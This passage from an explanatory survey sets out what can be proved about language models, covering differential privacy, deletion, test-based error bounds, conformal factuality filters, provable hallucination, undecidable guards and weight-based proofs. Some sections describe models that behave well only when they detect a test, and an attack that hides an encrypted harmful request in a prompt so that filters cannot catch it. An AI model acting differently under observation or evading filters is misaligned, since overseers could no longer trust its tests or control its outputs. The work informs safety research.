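Protecting everything a person contributed, rather than a single example, takes much more noise. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes two methods. Both begin by capping how many examples each person contributes, because otherwise the noise has to be large enough to hide the most prolific writer. The developer can then run ordinary DP-SGD with extra noise, or can draw random people instead of random examples for each batch and clip each person's combined contribution. A low cap needs less noise but discards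 data, and capping at the median number of examples per person worked well for the first method. The second method was usually better. In tests on a model with 350 million weights, using news articles and posts from a programming forum, both methods produced a better model than no fine-tuning.

Google already does something similar for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with everything on one device as the unit of privacy. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the training system cut the English model's privacy budget to a third. The paper measures privacy differently, but by the standard conversion the new budget corresponds to an epsilon of at most about 4.7 at a delta of one in ten billion. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new model as with an earlier private one. Because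 both models were private, the trial does not show how much performance is lost to privacy. The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

User-level privacy covers more of Brown and colleagues' examples than one might expect. It would protect the social security number in the Enron emails as long as only the husband had written it down, because the protection depends on how many people wrote about a secret, not whose secret it is. If Alice, Bob and Charlie have all written about the divorce, an epsilon of 2 for each person allows a combined factor of e<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. User-level privacy does not help with the Panama Papers. It also requires the developer to know who wrote what. A phone company or an email provider knows this, but someone who collects web pages usually doesn't, which is why Google settled for protecting sequences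 instead of users in VaultGemma.

Another reply is to promise less. Sinha (2026), in the conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, defines the threat as the extraction of one particular fine-tuning dataset. A hospital that fine-tunes on its own records can make that promise for each patient and list exactly which patients it covers. The promise is honest if the hospital does not also call the whole model private. The memory needed for private training is also falling. Clipping requires the length of each example's gradient, which takes a lot of memory to compute for long texts. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate those lengths with random probes instead. On Llama 3.2 1B they matched the usual method's results with much less memory, and their proof accounts for errors in the estimates.

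Brown and colleagues propose an approach that hardly needs differential privacy. A developer would pretrain only on text that its authors meant for everyone, then fine-tune a separate copy for each user on that user's own data. Because nobody else would use that copy, it couldn't leak the user's secrets to strangers. The first step is difficult because nobody has a reliable way to separate text that people meant for everyone from text that is merely accessible. Brown and colleagues also concede that, from the individual's point of view, training with differential privacy is better than training without it. That seems right, and it suggests that the disagreement is mostly about what a company may imply when it uses the word "private".

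### Removing data after training

People change their minds, delete posts and win court orders, but Brown and colleagues warn that a model trained before the deletion can act as an archive of text that its author has taken down.

With simple statistics, deletion is exact. To remove one person from an average, you subtract their number from the total and divide by one fewer. Nothing similar works for a language model, because each training step starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced. Without one person's data, every later gradient would have been slightly different, so there is no separate contribution to subtract. A developer can train the model further until it stops repeating that person's text, and can test whether it has stopped, but the test measures the model's behavior without proving that the data's influence is gone.

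Differential privacy gives you a partial guarantee before you ask for your data to be deleted. If a developer trained with an epsilon of 2 per person, the probability of any training outcome is already within a factor of e², or about 7.4, of what it would have been without your data. This bound applies to one person. If 1,000 people ask for deletion, the exponent for the group is 2,000, and the bound is too loose to be useful. A developer who trained without differential privacy can't offer even the individual guarantee. The only method certain to remove the data's influence is to retrain from the beginning without it, which for VaultGemma would mean another 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

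## What can be promised about how often a model will err?

Differential privacy bounds what a model can reveal about its training data. Most people who use a model care more about how often its answers will be wrong or harmful. Nobody knows how to calculate that from the weights, so developers have to estimate it from tests. Statistical methods can turn test results into a guarantee if the tests are a random sample of the uses the guarantee covers.

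### What a clean record allows

If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, it passes *n* independent tests, sampled at random from those uses, with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 3/*n*, this is about e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5 percent, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, meaning that a model with a higher rate would pass every test at most 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 prompts with no failures.

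If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the bound on its failure rate is 0.03 percent. Over a billion uses, that bound allows up to 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show it. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, which allows about 470,000 failures over the same billion uses. A developer that fixes the one failure and reruns the same tests until they all pass has no valid bound, because it has fitted the model to the sample.

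Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by the expected number of uses, under three definitions of failure. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave incoherent answers 6.1 percent of the time, while Google's Gemma gave almost none. Counting incoherent answers as failures would add about 61 million expected failures per billion such prompts for GPT-OSS and hardly any for Gemma. The sample size *n* is also easy to overstate. Each model produced 9,000 answers to only 90 prompts, so the answers are far from 9,000 independent samples of what people ask.

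A clean record is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model tested on a benchmark of 520 prompts, that it does harm at some rate and that it does harm half as often. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If they are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the model has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts at the higher rate and a 77 percent chance at the lower one, so a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter.

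Skilled attackers can test a model better than a fixed list of prompts can. If they break an unsafe model in 90 percent of attempts and a safe one in 10 percent, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If they break both kinds of model equally often, a failed attempt shows nothing about whether the model is safe, however high their success rate. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and a real red team (people hired to attack a model before release) seldom knows its own success rates.

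### When use does not resemble the tests

The rule of three covers only uses like those in the sample, and an adversary does not pick prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in ten billion makes a model explain how to build a weapon. Ten thousand random tests will almost certainly miss it, and the bound of 0.03 percent will still hold for ordinary use. But one person who finds the prompt can post it online, where thousands of people can copy it and get the same result every time.

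New tasks break the assumption even when nobody intends harm. A developer may test a model on questions from office workers and later sell it to hospitals, or give it tools it didn't have during the tests. The earlier results then don't establish how often the model will err in its new use.

Models that can tell when they are being tested pose a worse problem, because running more tests doesn't help. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, all 10,000 tests measure only how it behaves when tested, not in use. Kaur uses information theory to show that if a single policy governs all of a model's test answers, the tests together can't provide more evidence about the model than that policy reveals.

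For agents, the bound also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in a fixed order of steps, such as acquiring resources and then setting up its own servers. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, and the agent makes 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row and finishes with a probability of about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes among the 100 attempts, and the probability is 1.8 percent, nearly 20,000 times as high.

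The same test record therefore supports very different claims, depending on whether failures erase progress. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of the four steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, if each failure erases all progress, this record certifies with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

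Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests measure only an average success rate, which cannot establish this. Suppose one user in 100 knows a trick that makes every step succeed, and nobody else ever succeeds. Tests of single steps with random users will find a success rate of 1 percent. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000 for a two-step task, but the true figure is 1 in 100.

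### Deleting the doubtful claims

A developer can also choose an error rate in advance and remove any output that would keep the model from meeting it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this with any model, without knowing how the model works. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to factual claims in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

Their software first has GPT-4 answer a question and splits the answer into separate claims. It then scores each claim, for example by having GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counting how many of the new answers contain the claim. If the original answer includes the claims that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president and that he was born in Idaho, the first may appear in all five new answers and the second in only one. The software deletes every claim that scores below a cut-off and merges the rest into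 a shorter answer.

The cut-off comes from calibration questions, whose answers people have checked by hand. Suppose there are 99 of them and the developer wants 90 percent of answers to contain no false claim. For each question, the software finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim. It sorts the cut-offs from lowest to highest and adopts the 90th. A new question also has a lowest safe cut-off, but nobody knows it. If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all are ranked together. There is therefore a 90 percent probability that it is no higher than the adopted one, in which case every claim left in the answer is correct. This is essentially the ranking argument behind the order test for contamination. The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but with bad scores the software has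 to remove more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. GPT-4 did worst on short biographies, where the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25 to about 80 percent but removed roughly half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the method removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, the share rose by about as much and the method removed a tenth. When they split each dataset at random 1,000 times and calibrated on one half, the results closely matched the chosen rates on average. Results from single splits varied by about nine points, which is not surprising with 25 questions in each half.

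The deletions can change the meaning of an answer. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and added that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filter left two sentences about Sleepy John Estes, a blues guitarist. Both are true, but a user who wanted a different John Estes gets a confident answer about the wrong man.

An answer also counts as correct if the filter removes all its claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on newer models that were given reference documents, and found that strict targets produced many empty answers. They also deliberately broke exchangeability. When they calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and then filtered another model's answers, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share fell sharply when they replaced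 some true claims with plausible false ones. Putting the right proportion of false claims into the calibration data restored the guarantee but left more answers empty, and a developer would have to know that proportion in advance.

Several later methods try to keep answers more useful. Deleting one step of a calculation can leave the next step without support, so one extension keeps a step only if the steps it depends on also survive. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this requires a correct map of which claims depend on which, which may not exist in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws new answers from the part of the model's distribution where claims score well, instead of cutting claims out of a finished answer. The resulting answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when their claims depended on each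 other. The method struggles on the questions where users most need help, because the model gives such answers little or no probability.

All these guarantees depend on who or what decides which claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims themselves using Google and accepted subjective statements. Others use a second model as the judge, an option that *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the second model would accept the claims.

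### An average is not a promise to you

The 90 percent in the example is an average over questions. Suppose nine in ten medical questions are about common illnesses and the rest are about rare diseases. If the filtered answers are correct 99 percent of the time for common illnesses and 9 percent of the time for rare diseases, the average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 9, or 90 percent. The guarantee holds, but it would badly mislead a patient with a rare disease.

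The remedy is to calibrate separately for each group. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits Cherian and colleagues with extending the factuality guarantee to subgroups of prompts in 2024, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a version for groups the developer defines in advance. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the cut-off vary with the prompt. Its guarantee is also different. It is that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct answer, and the user still has to work out which one that is.

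Each group needs its own calibration data. In Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem, the permitted error rate can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of checked questions in the calibration data. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 percent therefore takes at least 99 checked questions per group, and guaranteeing one in a million takes at least 999,999. A guarantee for one person's question would need many checked questions exchangeable with it, which don't exist for an unusual question from an unusual person.

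### Why some models must invent facts

Filters remove false claims after a model has made them, but some models provably must make such claims. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers facts that follow from no rule, such as a stranger's birthday or where someone ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

Suppose the training data contains a million such statements, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, then predicts that about 20 percent of further statements from the same source will state facts that the training data lacks. The reasoning is that a source that has produced many one-off facts will keep producing them.

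A calibrated model here means one that produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does. Roughly 20 percent of such a model's statements must then be absent from its training data, and it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. If someone's birthday is missing from the data, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of that 20 percent is false. The result does not depend on the model's design, and it holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

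The proof also simplifies by assuming that each document contains at most one fact, that there are no prompts, and that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest. It gives no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times, or for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala note that books and articles usually appear in many places, so there is no purely statistical reason that a model must invent references. Models have still invented them, and lawyers who filed invented cases in court paid a $5,000 fine.

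In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". Anyone can turn a model into a fact-checker by accepting a statement when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice the fact-checker's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements, minus two corrections. A model that writes only truths would therefore make a good fact-checker, but no training procedure can make a good fact-checker for birthdays missing from the data.

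For arbitrary facts, their theorem gives a number. Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else, *E* the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. With 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20 percent, *N* is 100 million and *δ* is zero, the error rate is at least 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is barely above *s*, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for this setting.

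### What abstaining changes

The formula allows a model to err less if it is badly calibrated, which *δ* measures. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never invents anything because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem permits this because the program answers "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, so it is badly calibrated. Putting more admissions of ignorance into the training text would not be enough, since a model calibrated to the new text would still have to invent facts at the new rate *s*. The change has to come after pre-training, when developers can reward a model for something other than resembling text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before this later training and less so after it.

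OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid inventing answers by declining to respond.

Developers have had little reason to reward models for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, a model that is 80 percent sure has an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70 percent sure has an expected loss of 0.2 points and should decline.

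*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, tests a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined whenever its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent of questions, but right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. A company that advertises accuracy would see the drop in right answers as a step backwards. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer and the models answered only once, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

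These measurements cover one set of questions and don't guarantee the same results on another. They suggest that a developer can achieve a low rate of invented facts if it is willing to let its model say less, which is also how conformal filtering works.

### Error rates in a safety argument

A stated error rate is most useful for harms that are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to tolerate occasionally. It can support a claim that a new version gives wrong dosages no more often than the old one, or that a filter lets through fewer than 1 percent of the requests it should block. Even these claims should rest on the upper bound of the error rate, not the best estimate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example in which a company accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18, below the company's limit of 0.25. If that score were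 a failure rate based on nine failures in 50 tests, the 95 percent upper bound would be about 0.29, which would exceed the limit.

Testing becomes impractical when a single failure would be catastrophic. To show with 95 percent confidence that the expected number of failures in a billion uses is below one, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as a feasible maximum. For any rate of harm below about 1.4 in 100,000, passing all of those tests would reduce the odds that a model has that rate, rather than half that rate, by less than half. Over a billion uses, a rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would mean about 14,000 incidents.

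Extrapolation can predict failures somewhat beyond the number of queries tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method that predicts failures at the scale of real use from far fewer queries, and checks its forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to going from 10,000 tests to 10 million uses. The forecast assumes that the pattern in the tests continues at the larger scale, which is reasonable for many kinds of failure but not guaranteed for any.

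Nobody knows how often models help with biological or nuclear weapons, so Kaur does not claim that such help is too rare to measure. If it is too rare, Kaur argues, developers and regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in those categories and require other kinds of evidence.

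## Why can no one guarantee that a model's outputs will be harmless?

Another kind of evidence would be a proof that the software around a model blocks every harmful output. For that, someone has to write down exactly which outputs are forbidden, a program has to be able to tell whether an output breaks the rule, and the check has to be practical to run on every answer. "Do no harm" fails the first requirement because nobody has an exact version of it. "Never write a program that would delete the user's files" is much clearer, but no program can enforce it perfectly. Other rules are enforceable in principle but may take too much computing to be practical.

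### Rules that no program can enforce

A guard is a program that inspects an output before anyone uses it and passes or blocks it. If the rule is a list of banned phrases, a guard that enforces it perfectly is easy to write. It reads the text once and blocks it if a banned phrase appears. It can also use a little context, for instance by banning a word unless a certain other word comes right after it. But a list of phrases is a poor test of whether an output is harmless. If "bomb" is on the list, the guard blocks a Second World War essay that contains the word and passes bomb-making instructions that say "device" instead.

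A rule about what an output does is closer to what people care about. Suppose a model writes programs, and a rule forbids any program that would delete the user's files when run. If a guard could enforce this rule perfectly, an adversary could write a program that contains a copy of the guard and runs it on the program's own text. The program deletes the files if the guard passes it and does nothing if the guard blocks it. The guard is wrong either way, so a perfect guard can't exist.

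The same problem arises without trick programs. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the user's files if it finds one. To decide whether this program is dangerous, a guard would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. Amer and colleagues build their proof in the same way. For any program *P*, they construct another program that first runs *P* silently and then does harm, so it does harm exactly when *P* stops. A perfect guard could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

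Most of these ideas are old. In 1953, H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any property of the results that programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. Fred Cohen showed in 1987 that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, used Turing's result to show that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will harm humans. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to language models whose outputs describe programs. Amer and colleagues had to adapt the theorem because it covers only the results that programs return, and a program can wipe a disk without returning a result.

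Their main contribution is a general test for whether a rule can have a perfect guard, one that stops everything forbidden and lets everything else through. If a model can produce every possible string of characters, given the right prompt and random numbers, a perfect guard is possible exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a string breaks the rule.

Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the rule can serve as the guard. For the other half, you can use a perfect guard to decide whether any given string breaks the rule. You try prompts and random numbers in a fixed order until the model produces that string. The search must end, because the model can produce any string. You then give the guard the prompt and the string, and its output is the answer. The search and the guard together make an algorithm that decides the rule, so a perfect guard cannot exist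 if no such algorithm does.

A rule is undecidable if no algorithm can correctly decide every case. Any guard for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible. Neither better engineering nor using another language model as the guard can change this. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many harmless outputs. A guard that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on some output.

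A developer also cannot avoid this problem by training the model to behave so well that it needs no guard. If a model never writes a harmful program, there must be infinitely many harmless programs that it can never write. Running a program until it does harm confirms that it is harmful, but no procedure can list all the safe programs and no others. If a model wrote only safe programs and missed only finitely many of them, adding the missed ones to its possible outputs would produce such a list.

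Narrower rules can still be decidable. A guard can enforce a ban on programs that delete files within their first million steps by running each program for a million steps in a sealed environment. A developer can also restrict a model to programs that are certain to stop within a known number of steps. (Watching a program as it runs, and stopping it just before a forbidden action, is a different and often easier task.)

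### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at a maximum length, so they cannot produce every string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible answers of full length. Because that number is finite, a guard that checked each answer against a complete list of the forbidden ones would be perfect. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable rule, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. They note that this does not show that the guard for any particular limit requires a lot of computation or is infeasible. In practice, a length limit helps little when the rule concerns programs, because the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture fits in a few lines.

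The theorem also puts no lower bound on how often a guard errs in ordinary use. Suppose 99.9 percent of the responses from a company's customer service model come from a set of one million answers. The company could have people check all million, then install a guard that passes only the approved answers. If the checkers apply the rule correctly, nothing forbidden gets through, and the guard blocks a harmless answer less than 0.1 percent of the time. Amer and colleagues show that a guard like this exists for every rule, every distribution of outputs and every target error rate above zero. For an undecidable rule, though, no algorithm can correctly check every possible answer.

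Even if no guard can be perfect, a guard may still make almost no mistakes for honest users. Dishonest users, however, look for the mistakes. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, the attacker gets something forbidden past the guard one time in ten, and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however low the average error on everyone else's requests. The same calculation applies to decidable rules if the guard in use is imperfect.

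### Filters that would take too long

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. Developers want a filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* how an adversary could exploit that difference. The adversary uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time however many processors work on it, although its maker knows a shortcut.

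The adversary encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The adversary then has a small language model write an innocent-looking prompt, using those bits instead of random numbers to choose the words, much as a watermark does. The large model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle in, say, ten seconds, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that can run for only one second on each prompt cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. A filter that runs for ten seconds could, but it would lose much of its advantage of needing less computation than the large model.

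Some filters reword prompts instead of just accepting or rejecting them. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewording, a hidden request can survive it too. Progress on robust watermarks may therefore also help attackers who hide requests in prompts.

Checking the model's answers has a similar problem. Ball and colleagues construct a model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

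All these results depend on cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can solve the puzzles much faster than intended. They also show only that such models exist, not that today's chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived, since an ordinary chatbot does not search its prompts for hidden puzzles and act on what it finds. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum that people considered theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

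Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe. That conclusion seems too strong for a developer who trained the model and has good reason to believe it contains no hidden mechanism. The argument is more convincing for a company that puts a filter around somebody else's model, because the company cannot rule out such a mechanism by trying prompts.

A developer could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that it would then be unclear how to make the filter itself trustworthy, or why anyone would still use the untrusted model. This objection has some merit, but two models with different training may fail on different prompts, and an attacker would then have to get past both.

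### Writing the rule down

Even a perfect guard would enforce only the rule that someone wrote. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes a way to certify small neural networks that a language model writes from a specification, and gives the example of an outdated tax schedule. A network that applies last year's rates perfectly gets a valid certificate but calculates the wrong tax.

No one can look up what is harmful the way they can look up current tax rates, because harm depends on things that are not in the text. A table of dangerous drug doses can help a nurse prevent an overdose or help someone in despair take one. An explanation of a software flaw helps the maintainer fix it and a thief exploit it. A guard can check the prompt as well as the answer, but people can lie in the prompt about who they are and what they want.

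Answers that are each harmless can also cause harm when combined. A user might ask for a program that encrypts a folder, then start a new conversation and ask for one that runs on many computers at once, and later ask for a polite message requesting payment. Together these are most of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock people's files until they pay. Glukhov and colleagues describe attacks that combine permitted outputs this way. Amer and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis, which judges one output at a time. A rule that covered combinations would have to account for everything the user already knows, including answers from other companies' models.

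Sometimes an output causes harm only much later. Ball and colleagues imagine a model that writes a complex cost-cutting plan for a business, and the plan subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. Whether the plan harms anyone depends on which clients the firm turns away and what happens to them. They suggest that in some situations the only way to judge how harmful an action is is to carry it out.

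Undecidability is only part of the difficulty. Amer and colleagues extend their theorem to harm caused through a reader, but they assume an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that it "is not a theorem about persuasion". For human readers, the problem arises before any question of decidability, because there is no exact rule for a theorem to apply to. People who write rules can choose one about words, which is easy to enforce but misses much of what people mean by harm, or one about effects, which comes closer to that meaning but may be undecidable.

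Amer and colleagues argue that blocking anything doubtful is not automatically the safe choice for a developer. A research tool might withhold a hypothesis that would have led to a remedy, and a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar way to recognise a vulnerability. A filter might even suppress criticism that would have exposed a defect in its own rule. Users who agree to the filtering can't see what it removes, so their consent doesn't show that the removed material was unnecessary.

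These are only possibilities, because the theorem counts blocked outputs without showing that any of them is valuable. They still limit what a guarantee of safety can mean. If "safe" also requires the guard to pass every permitted output whose absence could cause harm, and nobody knows in advance which outputs those are, then the guard has to pass every permitted output. It cannot do that and also block every forbidden output when the rule is undecidable. A weaker promise may be achievable, such as that at least one useful answer gets through for each need on a list, but someone would have to write and defend that list.

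### Could a proof come from the weights?

A filter works without looking inside the model. But the developer has the weights and could try to prove something about the model itself. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's weights which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether that kind of understanding can produce a proof.

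In one study, researchers trained 151 tiny transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so anyone can prove how accurate such a model is by trying them all. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Nobody can try every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts of just 20 tokens.

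Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs by using what they had learned about how the models work. Each model has an attention mechanism that determines how much each number in the input counts. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47. The model then mostly copies the number that gets the most attention, so one can check only inputs with up to three different numbers and assume the worst about the rest, including the order of the numbers. Other proofs save more work by replacing parts of the model with simpler approximations. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

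| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 percent |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2 percent |
| Also approximate two parts of the model | 2 million | 61.0 percent |

The models are the same in every row, and only the proofs get weaker. Shorter proofs rely more on worst-case assumptions. If an explanation leaves out part of a model, the proof has to allow for that part always doing as much damage as it could. These allowances add up. If 100 parts can each independently shift a result by 1 in either direction, the total shift is typically about 10, but without knowing how the parts combine, a proof has to allow for 100. With the crudest approximations, the accuracy that Gross and colleagues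 could prove fell to 0.0003 percent. They call this build-up of unexplained errors a key challenge, and larger models have many more parts that can add to it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the same method for judging explanations. A program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance, and a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Judging explanations may be the method's main use for now, because it is still far from working on a large language model. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained meaningful bounds for small transformers that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and more general operations of the same family. They wrote these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI systems could take over writing the proofs,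 but they would still have to deal with the parts of the model that nobody can explain.

Guarantees for larger models are weaker. *BlockCert* (2025) describes TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, one block at a time. A theorem, written out in Lean, combines the errors in these descriptions into a bound for the whole model. But the errors are measured on a set of test prompts, and the theorem assumes a limit on how much each block can magnify an error. The paper explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all possible inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about a transformer's attention, such as which parts of the input get the most, but only for limited changes around a single input.

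None of these proofs is about harm. Gross and colleagues note that their method can bound any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. "The largest of four numbers" specifies a task completely. To prove from the weights that a model is harmless, someone would first need an exact definition of harm, which a guard also needs.

The interpretability teams at two leading developers have turned away from seeking complete explanations of their models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year its priorities have shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety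 work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, as newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their outputs and have a greater need for tools for examining their internals.

Fully understanding neural networks may still be more achievable than it once seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts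 as a single job.

If the hypothesis is right, it removes one reason to think that large models are beyond understanding. But knowing what nearly every neuron responds to does not bound what the neurons do together on every prompt. Gross and colleagues found that worst-case errors can make a bound useless even when the actual errors are small. In a large model, the few percent of neurons left unexplained would also be a great many.

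Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also found neurons easier to interpret than earlier researchers had assumed, and tested how useful this is for safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also studied "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. A filter would not have to catch this knowledge if it were really gone, but most of the methods they tested seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

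## Can safety be proved for the system around the model instead?

A developer who cannot prove that a model's outputs are harmless may still be able to prove something about the effects those outputs can have. An agent's text has an effect only when other software acts on it, for instance by sending an email or paying a bill. That software is ordinary code that engineers know how to reason about, so a guarantee about it doesn't have to depend on the model's weights.

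### Stopping an action just before it happens

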